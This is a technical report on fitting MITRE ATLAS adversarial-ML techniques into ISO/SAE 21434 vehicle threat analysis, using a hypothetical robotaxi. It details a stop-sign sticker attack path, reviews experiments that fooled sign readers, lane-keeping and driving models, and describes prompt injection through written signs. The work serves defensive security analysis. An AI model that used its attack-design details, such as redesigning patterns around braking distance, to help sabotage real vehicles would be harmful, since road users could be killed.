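A catalogue entry describes an attack on AI systems in general, while a threat scenario in a TARA concerns one asset of one vehicle and leads to a particular harm. To get from one to the other, an analyst defines the item and its assets, discards entries that cannot apply to the vehicle, and ties each remaining entry to an asset and a security property. The analyst then writes the damage scenario and the threat scenario, builds the attack path, and records the catalogue entries behind it. ISO/SAE 21434 leaves the method open, so this order is a practical choice. Teams may have to return to an earlier step, for instance when a technique targets an asset missing from their list.

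Copying catalogue techniques straight into a TARA would skip most of the work of turning them into threat scenarios for a particular vehicle. In *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles*, Ebrahimi, Striessnig and colleagues (2022) criticise automotive threat modelling for listing isolated threats and ignoring how the parts of the vehicle connect. They define an attack path as a sequence of steps from a valid attack surface, meaning a place where an attacker can reach the system, to an asset. They argue that without the path, the feasibility rating and the risk value could be inaccurate. They also want each threat to be traceable to the part of the system that gives rise to it. A list of ATLAS techniques alone would not allow this because it does not describe the parts of any vehicle.

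### Define the item and its assets

The taxi and its design are hypothetical. The item under analysis is its automated driving function, from the cameras to the braking command. A neural network turns images from a forward camera into a list of detected signs, and the planner stops the taxi at a junction only if the list contains a stop sign. The map does not record stop signs, the taxi receives no sign information by radio, and nobody aboard can intervene.

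The analyst should write down such details before opening a catalogue, because they determine how far an attack can get. Dede and colleagues describe a scenario with altered road signs and recommend comparing detected signs with a digital map and receiving sign information by radio. If the taxi did either, the attack path might need steps beyond placing a sticker.

The same scenario lists recognition algorithms, sensors and vehicle functions as affected assets. These are too broad for a TARA, since "vehicle functions" could mean anything from the wipers to the brakes. For the taxi, the asset is the detector's output, the list of signs that the planner receives. The sign itself lies outside the item. It belongs to the road authority, and the taxi's maker cannot protect it. The network's parameters are also an asset, but the sticker doesn't change them, so an analyst who chose them here would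 look for file tampering that hadn't happened.

### Discard entries that cannot apply

The platform filter first removes the entries on AI agents. ATLAS has no separate field for an attack's preconditions, so the analyst has to find them in the descriptions. The table shows decisions on five of the remaining techniques.

| ATLAS technique | What the attacker needs | Situation for the taxi | Decision |
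|---|---|---|---|
| Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034) | A service whose running costs rise with use | The network runs on the taxi's own computer | Discard, but keep the sub-technique Resource-Intensive Queries, which can cause delay |
| AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) | An interface for sending inputs to the model | No public interface, but someone could run a salvaged camera unit on a bench | Keep |
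| White-Box Optimization (AML.T0043.000) | The model's architecture and parameters | Every taxi stores them in encrypted form | Keep |
| Black-Box Transfer (AML.T0043.002) | A substitute model close enough to the original | Public datasets of road signs exist | Keep |
| Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041) | Access to the place where the model's data originate | Public streets | Keep |

An analyst should discard an entry only if the vehicle lacks something the attack depends on. Encrypting a model's parameters makes them hard to obtain, but they are still in the vehicle, so the analyst should keep White-Box Optimization and account for the difficulty in the feasibility rating. If the analyst dropped the entry, nobody would have a reason to look at it again when a researcher published a way around the encryption.

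Sometimes only part of an entry applies to a particular vehicle. In the second scenario by Dede and colleagues, an attacker breaks in through the head unit, which runs the vehicle's screen and entertainment system, and makes small changes to the scene description sent to the planner. The changes exploit weaknesses in a planner trained by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial, error and reward. The taxi's planner follows written rules, so this part of the attack does not apply. The break-in is still a threat because a forged message could delete the stop sign from the list. The analyst therefore keeps the scenario as a conventional network threat.

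Each discarded entry needs a note of the design fact that ruled it out. If the maker later replaced the rule-based planner with a learned one, analysts could use these notes to find the entries to reopen.

### Tie each entry to an asset and a security property

One technique can produce several threats. According to MITRE, the effects of Craft Adversarial Data range from misclassification to missed detections to maximising energy consumption. For the taxi, these effects lead to different results:

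- The network reports the stop sign as a speed limit sign. The output has lost its integrity, and the taxi may slow down but does not stop. Dede and colleagues use this version in their scenario.
- The network reports no sign. The output has lost its integrity, and the taxi does not slow down at all.
- The pattern slows the network so much that the list arrives after the taxi has crossed the stop line. The output has lost its availability.

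A missed sign can also look like a loss of availability, because a detection is absent. Ghosh (2024), in *Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles*, lists an object with a false appearance under integrity but an object that the camera can no longer perceive under availability. Ghosh is classifying the object on the road. For the detector's output, integrity fits better, because the list of detected objects arrives on time but is wrong. A team needs one convention for such cases, or two analysts may enter the same sticker under different properties and count it twice.

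### Write the damage scenario

The damage depends on what the vehicle does with the wrong output, which a general catalogue cannot cover. The analyst has to add the vehicle function, the driving situation and the consequence. For the taxi, the function is stopping where a sign requires it. The situation is a city junction that the taxi approaches at 40 km/h while a cyclist with right of way is crossing. The damage scenario is then: "The taxi enters a junction without stopping and hits a crossing cyclist, who suffers life-threatening or fatal injuries."

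This wording omits the sticker because several threat scenarios can lead to the same damage scenario, as Ebrahimi and colleagues point out. An attacker who uses a forged message to delete the sign from the list causes the same collision, so both threats can share one damage scenario and one impact rating.

Dede and colleagues rate the impact of altered signs as medium to high, depending on the marking and its role in other driving functions. The analyst narrows that range by naming the sign and the junction. A sticker that hides a no-parking sign might cost the operator a fine, while one on a stop sign could kill someone.

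The analyst also has to trace the consequence through to the resulting harm. One of Ghosh's damage scenarios is physical injury to occupants or other road users, which has a severe safety impact. Another is a traffic rule violation, such as misclassification at a four-way stop, which has a moderate financial impact. The taxi's failure fits both. An analyst who stopped at "the taxi ignores a stop sign" could choose the second scenario and rate a potentially fatal attack as having only a moderate financial impact.

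### Why an ATLAS impact is not a damage scenario

The word "impact" means different things in ATLAS and in a TARA. In ATLAS, Impact is a tactic, which MITRE defines as trying to manipulate, interrupt, erode confidence in or destroy AI systems and data. In a TARA, the impact rating grades the harm in a damage scenario.

The sticker achieves the ATLAS impact as soon as the network misses the sign, when the taxi may still be 50 metres from the junction and nobody is hurt. If the junction is empty, or the taxi detects the cyclist and brakes, the attack on the model has succeeded but the damage scenario has not occurred. An analyst who copied "Evade AI Model" into the damage column would have no injury to grade for safety, because evasion describes only the state of the model.

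ATLAS has an entry for consequences outside the attacked system, External Harms (AML.T0048). Its sub-techniques cover financial harm, reputational harm, societal harm, harm to users and the theft of intellectual property. None of them describes a physical injury. MITRE's example of societal harm is the exposure of children to vulgar content. Societal harm would be the closest match for a cyclist in a collision, since the cyclist is a member of the public and not a user of the taxi, but the label does not indicate how badly the cyclist is hurt.

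A technique under the Impact tactic belongs at the end of the attack path, where the asset loses its security property. The damage scenario covers what happens on the road afterwards.

### Write the threat scenario and build the attack path

The threat scenario connects the means, the asset, the security property and the damage: "An attacker puts a printed sticker on a stop sign. The detector's output omits the sign and so loses its integrity, and the taxi enters the junction without stopping and hits a cyclist." It leaves out how the attacker computed the sticker's pattern. The several ways to compute it are separate attack paths under the same threat scenario.

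Dede and colleagues describe the attack in three steps. First, the attacker studies the target's camera and classifier, tries out several patterns and runs physical experiments. The attacker then alters the sign, and finally a passing vehicle misreads it. ATLAS divides the first step more finely, which helps because each part needs different skills and equipment. But the catalogue does not order its techniques for a given attack, so the analyst has to do that. One possible path for the taxi has seven steps.

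| Step | Attacker's action | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read what the maker's engineers have published about their sign recognition | Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000) |
| 2 | Download a public dataset of road signs and a similar model | Acquire Public AI Artifacts (AML.T0002) |
| 3 | Train a substitute sign recogniser | Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts (AML.T0005.000) |
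| 4 | Compute a pattern that hides a stop sign from the substitute | Black-Box Transfer (AML.T0043.002) |
| 5 | Print the pattern as a weatherproof sticker | Physical Countermeasures (AML.T0008.003) |
| 6 | Put the sticker on a stop sign on the taxi's route | Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041) |
| 7 | Let the taxi approach, so that its network misses the sign | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) |

Verify Attack (AML.T0042) is absent because MITRE defines it as a test through an interface to the target model or on an offline copy of it, and this attacker has neither. The first real test therefore takes place on the street.

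A second path starts with a salvaged camera unit. The attacker shows it thousands of signs, records its outputs and trains the substitute on them, which is Train Proxy via Replication (AML.T0005.001). The attacker can also hold the printed sticker in front of the unit, which adds Verify Attack to the path. This path requires hardware that the first one does not, but the attacker knows whether the sticker works before using it on the road. The analyst should list the two paths separately because they may receive different feasibility ratings.

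The descriptions in ATLAS leave out the physical conditions of an attack, so the analyst has to add the values for the vehicle. Dede and colleagues note that changes in lighting and viewing angle, motion blur, and image resizing can weaken an adversarial pattern. An attacker can allow for such changes when computing the pattern, for example by testing each version under random transformations. Suppose the taxi's camera can read a stop sign from 60 metres, and the taxi must start braking 20 metres before the sign. At 40 km/h, the taxi covers the 40 metres between these points in 3.6 seconds. A camera that takes 30 images a second records 108 images in that time. If the planner accepts a sign after a handful of clear detections, the sticker has to work in nearly all 108 images.

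### The finished record

The record below combines the parts. Its last column shows that the analyst took mostly information about the attacker from the catalogues and added mostly information about the vehicle and the road.

| Field | Entry for the illustrative taxi | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Automated driving function, from cameras to braking command | Analyst |
| Asset | List of detected signs that the planner receives | Analyst, narrowed from the assets in Dede and colleagues |
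| Security property | Integrity | Analyst, from the effects that MITRE lists for Craft Adversarial Data |
| Driving situation | City junction, approach at 40 km/h, cyclist crossing with right of way | Analyst |
| Damage scenario | The taxi enters the junction without stopping and hits the cyclist, with life-threatening or fatal injuries | Analyst |
| Threat scenario | A sticker on the stop sign makes the output omit the sign, which leads to the damage scenario | Means from Dede and colleagues, the rest from the analyst |
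| Attack path | The seven steps from published research to missed sign | Techniques from MITRE, order and vehicle details from the analyst |
| Assumptions | No stop signs in the map, no sign information by radio, no one aboard who can intervene | Analyst |
| Catalogue references | ATLAS release 2026.07, with the seven identifiers; ENISA and Joint Research Centre report of 2021, attack scenario 1 | Catalogues |

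The assumptions need their own row because the scenario depends on them. If the maker added stop signs to the map, someone would have to check whether the planner now stops even when the camera detects no sign.

### Record the identifier and the release

The identifiers of ATLAS entries occasionally change. In an older copy of the catalogue hosted by a third party, MITRE's entry for publishing poisoned datasets is AML.T0019. Release 2026.07 no longer has that identifier and lists the same attack as AML.T0115.000. A reader who found only "AML.T0019" in an old TARA would not find it in the current catalogue.

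An entry can also keep its identifier while its scope grows. AML.T0000, the first step in the taxi's path, was previously called "Search for Victim's Publicly Available Research Materials" and covered research. It is now called "Search Open Technical Databases" and also covers technical documentation. For a vehicle, that could include a supplier's data sheets, which would make the first step easier than the older text suggests.

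The modification dates on entries in MITRE's data file are a poor guide to what has changed. Most entries, including all seven techniques in the taxi's path, are dated 27 May 2026, which suggests a bulk edit. A team that reviews its TARA each year would do better to keep a copy of the release it used and compare the text of the entries it cited with the latest release.

### How Ghosh derived threat scenarios for a camera system

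Few published vehicle analyses appear to cite ATLAS identifiers, so there is little evidence of how well the procedure works in practice. Ghosh's doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, which Ford sponsored, contains one of the more detailed TARAs of a perception system. The item is the part of an automated vehicle that classifies objects in camera images. The thesis's tables of threats and attack paths have no ATLAS identifiers.

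Seven assets follow the data through this system:

1. the camera's view
2. the raw image
3. the image in transmission
4. the hardware
5. the image-processing code
6. the interface between that code and the classifier
7. the classifier's code

Six damage scenarios range from injury to the publication of sensitive images. Ghosh then paired each asset with STRIDE's six types of threat. Repudiation (denying an action) and elevation of privilege did not apply to any asset, which left spoofing, tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Seven assets and four types make 28 combinations. Five contained no threat, so there were 23 threat scenarios, such as tampering with the camera's view.

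The attacks came in only at the next step, as paths that realise a scenario. A sticker on the lens is one path for tampering with the camera's view, and malware is one path for tampering with the classifier's code. The path for spoofing the camera's view is a remote attack that creates lens flare or ghost images. An analyst who starts from ATLAS works in the opposite direction, from known attacks to the assets they affect.

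The grid makes the analyst consider every asset, including those with no well-known attacks. It is less reliable for finding attacks, since the attack paths depend on what the analyst already knows. It can also leave out threats. One of the six damage scenarios includes the loss of the classifier's intellectual property, but no information-disclosure scenario leads to it, and confidentiality is not among the security properties listed for the classifier's code. The grid therefore doesn't show that an attacker might copy the model. An analyst who also went through ATLAS would find the entry Extract AI Model and have to decide which asset it threatens.

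Ghosh analysed the same system a second time with STPA-Sec, a method that starts from unacceptable losses and looks for insecure interactions between parts of a system, including objects on the road. The resulting 27 causes include altering an object's appearance with tape or paint, projecting light onto it, and showing the camera an adversarial image. Ghosh concludes that STPA-Sec captures malicious interactions with the surroundings better than ISO/SAE 21434, because the standard is meant for electrical and electronic assets in the vehicle. STPA-Sec has no risk rating of its own, so the thesis proposes that analysts find the causes with STPA-Sec, sort them with STRIDE and rate them as in ISO/SAE 21434.

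The taxi example suggests that the objection applies more to a narrow list of assets than to the standard. The sticker fits an ordinary TARA if the asset is the detector's output and the analyst treats the street in front of the camera as an attack surface. A team whose system diagram ends at the camera's housing would probably miss the sticker, and STPA-Sec could help such a team.

### How ATHENA joins a threat matrix to ISO/SAE 21434

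Lin's talk *ATHENA*, given at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2023, presented a matrix of attacks on connected vehicles. Lin, a researcher at the security company CyCraft, presented it as the vehicle counterpart to ATT&CK and ATLAS.

The project grew out of a consulting case. A client wanted to protect the control unit for body functions against forged signals. It installed software that detects abnormal program flow, but a program that receives a forged signal still runs normally, so the software does not stop the attack. A different team then tested the whole vehicle by breaking in through the telematics unit and the head unit. The analysis, the defence and the test each dealt with a different attack. Lin concludes that TARA results do not carry over well into countermeasures and test programmes.

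ATHENA is meant to link these stages. The analyst lists the features of each component and draws up a matrix of its potential risks. For the telematics unit, the features include Linux, remote control and a connection to the internal network. This resembles discarding entries that do not apply. The analyst then connects the components into attack paths. Lin shows four, including one from the telematics unit through the gateway to the body control unit. The analyst uses the matrix to find countermeasures for the techniques on these paths and counts how often each recurs. Network segmentation comes up 49 times and a security operations centre for vehicles 42 times. The testers base their test plan on the same analysis. In the example, they plant a backdoor, search for access keys, use the keys to move to another component and then listen in on the internal network.

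The taxi's record could serve the same purpose. A test engineer who reads AML.T0043.002 in it would know to attack the detector with patterns made with a substitute model rather than with random noise or dirt on the sign.

The example in the talk consists entirely of network intrusion, so an attack using a sticker would not fit in it. Lin listed tactics for autonomous vehicles and roadside equipment as future additions, along with case studies and a mapping to Annex 5 of UN Regulation No. 155.

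## Which catalogued attacks have worked against vehicles and driving software?

Researchers have made production cars misread speed limits, steer towards the wrong lane and stop for a picture of a sign. All of these attacks count as Evade AI Model in ATLAS. The evidence is weaker for the taxi's case, in which a sticker hides a stop sign. In the largest test on commercial cars, such stickers worked on one of the two car models that could read stop signs. In simulation, stickers often fooled the camera network but did not make the vehicle run the stop sign until researchers redesigned them around the vehicle's braking distance.

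### Early demonstrations, 2019 to 2021

The best-known demonstrations are now five to seven years old. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed, altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving, though they were designed without access to the reader's internals. In the same year, Tencent's Keen Security Lab put a few small stickers on a road. Tesla's Autopilot took them for a lane marking and steered towards the oncoming lane.

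In February 2020, the security company McAfee reported that a strip of black tape on the "3" of a 35 mph sign made the camera in a 2016 Tesla read the limit as 85, and the car began to accelerate under cruise control. A newer version of the same supplier's camera did not misread the sign. Later that year, researchers at Ben-Gurion University showed a phantom stop sign for a fraction of a second in an advertisement on a digital billboard, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the road.

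The 2021 "dirty road patch" attack targeted lane centring in OpenPilot, Comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system. The patch looked like dirt on the asphalt. In 80 scenarios built from recorded drives, it pushed the simulated car out of its lane more than 97.5% of the time, on average in under a second, which is faster than most drivers react.

An analyst can cite these results as proof that physical attacks on driving functions are possible, but each came from one generation of hardware and software. The attacks all added something to the scene or changed its meaning. None made a production car overlook a sign, as the taxi scenario requires.

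### Stickers on traffic signs, tested on four commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, tested hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. All four came from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The team agreed with the makers not to reveal which model was which. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed-limit signs, including one that could read both.

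The team reproduced three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE. They computed each attack's pattern on two publicly available detectors and then tried the printed result on the cars, a technique listed in ATLAS as Black-Box Transfer. They tested 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car, running each three times at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in afternoon sun. With clean signs, every car read the sign every time.

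Only two of the 30 combinations ever worked. Both succeeded in all three runs, hiding a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which transferred the attacks between research models. For the taxi, the more relevant result is that two of the 12 stop-sign combinations worked.

The other cars may still be vulnerable, because three failed attacks in three runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 63%. The low speed also favoured the cars, because their cameras had much longer to detect the sign than they would at 30 mph. The team counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, so the test did not directly measure whether an automated vehicle would have braked.

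The study shows that a published success rate can be a poor predictor of whether an attack will work on other cars. FTE had the highest reported transfer rate of the three attacks, 89.8%, and its inventors had demonstrated it on one commercial car, but it failed on all four cars tested in this study. RP2 had the lowest reported rate, 18.9%, and was one of the two attacks that worked.

### Why remembered signs make hiding harder

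Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it is hidden. They parked each car in front of a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Those three cleared the sign from memory only after passing its position, however long that took.

A car that stores the signs it detects needs to detect a sign only once, so an attack that hides a sign must work at every moment on the approach when the car could otherwise detect it. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work only once.

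The researchers turned this into a formula. Let *d* be the distance over which the camera can detect the sign, *v* the vehicle's speed and *t* the time the car needs to store a detection. The approach then contains *m* = *d*/(*vt*) chances to store the sign. If the attack fools the model with probability *f* at each chance, then:

- a hiding attack succeeds with probability *f*^*m*
- an appearing attack succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*

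When *f* varies with distance, the hiding formula multiplies the different values. With *f* at 50% and five chances, a hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and an appearing attack about 97%, although the two would look equally good in tests of the model alone.

To estimate how often a sticker attack will succeed, an analyst needs to know how long the taxi takes to store a sign, as well as how often the sticker fools the network. At 40 km/h, the taxi has 3.6 seconds between first being able to read a stop sign and having to brake. Suppose a sticker fools the network 90% of the time. If the taxi needs a full second to store a sign, the attack succeeds on about 68% of approaches. If it needs a tenth of a second, the attack succeeds on about 2%.

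The formula treats the chances as independent. If one cause, such as glare, weakens detection along the whole approach, the attack will succeed more often than the formula predicts.

Memory also doesn't explain the results on the individual cars. The car that the two stickers fooled had a stop-sign memory, and the car without one resisted all six stop-sign attacks. Wang and colleagues call the memory a potential major factor, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. Another possible explanation is that the cars' detectors differ from the ones the team used to compute the patterns.

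### Tracking, braking distance and other sensors

In an earlier study from the same group, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) examined how detection errors affect braking. They printed attacked stop signs, filmed them from the roadside angle at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors found the sign in each distance range. They then fed those detection rates into a driving simulator with a complete chain of tracking, planning and control, and ran each case ten times from different starting positions at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

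Five combinations of attack and detector averaged a success rate of about 45% when tested on the detector alone, but none made the simulated vehicle run the stop sign.

Tracking explains much of this. In the settings the study took from published systems, a tracker starts to follow an object after three or four consecutive detections and drops it only after five to 40 consecutive misses. The taxi's camera takes 30 images a second, so at the 40-miss setting an attack would have to keep the sign hidden for about 15 metres of travel after the tracker had picked it up.

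The attacks were also effective at the wrong distances. At 30 mph, the simulated vehicle needs about 15 metres to stop. One SIB sticker worked well at long range, but at 15 to 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of images, so the tracker was tracking the sign while the vehicle still had room to stop.

The study's highest model-level success rate, 71.2% for RP2 against the YOLO v2 detector, overstates the attack's effect. It averages nine distance ranges, and in the five beyond 20 metres the detector could not find even a clean sign. The average for the four nearer ranges is about 35%. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one. It is worth checking how a detector performed without the attack before citing a success rate for a hiding attack.

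The result of zero violations depends on hard braking. When the team set the deceleration at 6 m/s², an unmodified FTE sticker caused no violations at 35 mph. At 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20% of runs with the tracker settings of Baidu's Apollo driving software and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source system. Gentle braking has to begin earlier (at about 36 metres instead of 20), where the sign is smaller in the image and easier to hide. The illustrative taxi slows at about 3.1 m/s², so the 20% and 50% figures fit it better than the zero.

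The researchers then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances that matter for braking. The violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points on average. For FTE against YOLO v5, the redesign increased the success rate against the detector from 41.0% to 62.3%. The violation rate rose from zero to 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. At 25 mph it stayed at zero, and a further adjustment raised it only to 10%.

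| Study | Attack | Success on the model | Success on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023, simulated driving | RP2 on YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| Same study | FTE on YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| Same study | Redesigned FTE on YOLO v5 | 62.3% | 0%, 80% and 100% at 25, 30 and 35 mph |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024, calculated with sign memory | RP2, white-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Same study | SIB, white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
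| Same study | FTE, white-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Same study | Average of all three, transferred to six other detectors | 39.1% | 12.6% |

System-level success means that the simulated vehicle crossed the stop line in the first study, and that the car never stored the sign in the second. The rows are therefore not directly comparable, but in both studies attacks with model-level figures of 40% to 70% had almost no effect on the system. The redesigned FTE attack shows that this gap between model-level and system-level results can also close quickly once an attacker takes the vehicle into account.

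The gap is smaller for some other objects. In the same simulator, a printed T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from the detector led to a collision with the pedestrian in about 47% of runs in its original form and in 82% after redesign. The rate rose with speed. At 25 mph, the original pattern caused no collisions for two of the three detectors, but at 35 mph it caused them in at least 60% of runs for every detector.

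Other sensors can also prevent a fooled model from causing an accident. Radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) can detect the cyclist, so a taxi that misses the stop sign may still brake in time. They do little to recover the missed sign itself, because they do not read what is printed on it. Neither study measured whether other sensors would prevent a collision, since both tested only how the sign was recognized.

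### OpenPilot in 2025 and robot cars in 2026

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on the neural network that OpenPilot uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead. The attacks added computed patterns to the image of that car in recorded video. The strongest attack caused an average error of 34.45 metres when the car was within 20 metres, and about 8 metres when it was farther away. Ordinary random noise caused an average error of only 0.30 metres at close range, so the network's weakness is specific to crafted patterns.

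The experiment produced an error of 34 metres on a car less than 20 metres away, but it does not show that the attack would cause a collision, because no vehicle was driven and the test did not include OpenPilot's control loop or the driver. The attacker edited the video frames directly, so in a TARA the result supports a threat in which someone already has access to the camera feed. It is weak evidence for a physical attack, such as a sticker on a bumper.

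The same team tested stop-sign detection, using a separate detector (YOLOv8) rather than OpenPilot. Random noise did nearly as much harm as a simple computed attack, with the detector finding 63% of stop signs under noise and 61% under the attack. It found 89% under the attack that had been strongest on the distance task. An analyst can therefore infer little about an attack's rank on one driving task from its rank on another.

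Some defences reduced one kind of error but caused another. Randomly resizing and padding the images cut the worst close-range error from 34 metres to about 5, but it introduced errors of more than 20 metres in the opposite direction for cars 60 to 80 metres away.

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested attacks on a small wheeled robot that uses a single camera to follow a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. They ran each attack ten times, and each run had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack.

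| Attack on the robot | Average steering deviation (robot's own scale) | Effect on computing |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the steering output after the network | 0.72 | Almost none |
| Repeatedly computed changes to the camera image | 0.42 | Frame rate down 68.5% |
| False lane lines projected onto the floor | 0.27 | Almost none |
| Delaying or dropping images | Below 0.1 | Frame rate down about 75% |

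The projected lane lines are the only attack that requires no access to the robot's software. The others assume that the attacker has already broken in, and an attacker who can overwrite the steering command does not need to fool a neural network. For the taxi, those attacks belong at the end of a conventional intrusion path like those the Automotive Threat Matrix describes.

The projection result is still useful because it repeats the phantom and lane-sticker demonstrations of 2019 and 2020 under controlled conditions, with repeated runs. The robot had no second sensor, no defences and no traffic around it. Above 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h), its ordinary driving became too unsteady for the team to isolate an attack's effect, so the figures cannot be scaled up to a taxi at 40 km/h.

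### End-to-end and language-based driving models

An end-to-end model may have neither a separate list of signs nor a tracker, two of the barriers that protected the simulated vehicle in 2023. Most tests so far score planned paths or simulated drives, so it is not settled whether such models are easier to attack in practice.

*Off the Rails* (2026) describes patches that an attacker could reuse in many scenes against planners that generate the vehicle's path directly. On one recorded drive from NAVSIM, a benchmark for planned trajectories, the patches raised the collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3% for two planners and from 8.3% to 25.0% for a third. These percentages fit a sample of only 12 scenes, which would mean the third planner went from one collision to three. The result from all the drives together is more solid, with the share of dangerously short times to collision rising from 4.9%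 to 22.8% for one planner.

*AD²* (2026) describes attacks on two end-to-end models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in a simulator where the vehicle's actions change what it sees next. The researchers chose simulation because covering the same scenarios with a real vehicle would be expensive. They use a standard driving score that multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. Running a stop sign multiplies the score by 0.8, and hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5. A vehicle that finishes its route and runs one stop sign therefore scores 80 out of 100, whether or not anyone was crossing. Analysts should check which infractions caused a drop in the score, because they could underrate an attack if they treat a small drop as a minor effect.

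Some newer driving models take text as well as images and write out their reasoning before they plan a path. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested two of these, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. They corrupted only the text instruction, using scrambled words, odd capitals and wrong characters that kept the meaning intact. In 50 simulated drives, this pushed the vehicle off its expected path in 72% of cases for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5.

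An attack counted as successful here if the vehicle's position was worse than in the same drive with clean text, by more than a set threshold and for a sustained period, even if the vehicle did not crash. A separate test used 195 recorded samples, in which the planned path did not affect later images. In the cases where the attack had degraded the first model's path, the collision rate was 15.6%, about six percentage points higher than with clean text.

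The full system weakened the attack on road signs, but here it seems to have strengthened the attack. On the recorded samples, the attack degraded the path in only 34% and 12% of cases, even though the attacker could try many corruptions and keep the best. In the simulated drives, each corruption was random, but small errors could build up from one moment to the next. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different definitions of success, but it suggests that feedback between the vehicle and its surroundings can increase an error as well as correct it.

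Corrupted text often changed a model's written reasoning without changing the driving path, and sometimes changed the path with little change in the reasoning. A manufacturer therefore could not rely on reading the reasoning to catch such an attack. A simple filter that normalised spelling and capitals was more useful, cutting the rate at which the attack altered the first model's reasoning from 84% to 43%.

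An attacker would have to reach the text input first, for example through a speech interface. Signs offer a more direct route to models that can read. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, put misleading written instructions in the camera's view and tested them on four systems built on vision-language models, including a driving agent and a real robotic vehicle. The attack works because the model reads the words correctly and treats them as a command. It is a form of prompt injection, which belongs with the ATLAS entries on generative AI, so an analyst who had filtered ATLAS for predictive AI would miss it.

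### Grosse and Alahi's review of the research

*A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024) reviews more than 170 papers on attacks against the AI components of automated vehicles, from perception to control. The papers cover adversarial examples, backdoors, privacy breaches and model copying. The review introduces qualitative measures of exposure and severity to judge what the attacks mean in practice.

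The names are easily confused with those in the HARA, where exposure refers to the driving situation. Grosse and Alahi apply the term to potential attacks, so an analyst cannot use their values in the table that determines an ASIL. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that the review is also not a complete TARA.

The paper's main finding is that the field needs more realistic security evaluations. The authors also call for a better balance between sensors, types of learning, assumptions about the attacker and kinds of attack. They want more research on attacks during training, the transfer of attacks between models, whole systems, and effective defences.

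The tests on commercial cars address the second and third of these, but only for traffic signs. Nearly every experiment described above attacks a camera, so the imbalance between sensors remains. Very few studies test whole systems. For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) started with 9,748 search results, cut them to 1,125 by publication venue, and ended with 21 papers that showed an attack on the vehicle's surroundings causing the system to fail.

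Brighente and Conti (2024) argue that the most common attacks on driving AI make unrealistic assumptions about the attacker, such as access to the model's parameters. This is a fair objection to the white-box results in the table above, but it is weaker for a vehicle than for a model on a guarded server, because every taxi carries its model's parameters on board.

### Has anyone attacked a vehicle this way on the road?

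By 2025, reviewers had found no documented case of a catalogued attack working against a vehicle in ordinary traffic. Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2025) sort the evidence into four levels. At the first, researchers have shown a weakness in an algorithm on a task unrelated to driving. At the second, they have shown it on a driving task such as sign recognition, and at the third, on a test vehicle or a car under safe conditions. The fourth level is a reported case on a vehicle in ordinary traffic.

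By this scale, the OpenPilot video tests reach the second level and the four commercial cars reach the third. The cases that Fernández Llorca and colleagues place at or near the fourth level are accidents and malfunctions with no apparent attacker. One is a Tesla's collision with a truck, which they say probably had a benign cause. They know of no poisoning incidents and no reports of models stolen from automated vehicles. None of the ATLAS case studies up to CS0045 involves a road vehicle.

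The absence of reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because few people could notice such an attack. According to the same article, police often record only the scene, the damage and any traffic violations. Finding out what an automated system perceived can require the manufacturer's help and special software, and many investigators have no training in these systems. The taxi's attacker could also peel the sticker off the sign before anyone examined it. The best remaining evidence would be the camera images from the seconds before the crash, if the taxi had kept them.

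## How is the feasibility of an adversarial attack rated?

ISO/SAE 21434 defines attack feasibility as the ease of successfully carrying out the actions in an attack path, so analysts rate the effort an attack takes and do not need to know its frequency. They cannot estimate the likelihood of a sticker attack from past frequency, because there are no recorded attacks on vehicles in ordinary traffic.

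Annex G of the standard gives three example approaches to rating feasibility. The attack-potential approach adds up points for the time, skill and other things the attacker needs. The CVSS approach uses a formula from a scoring system for software flaws, and the attack-vector approach considers only how close the attacker has to be. For the sticker on the stop sign, the ratings range from very low to high.

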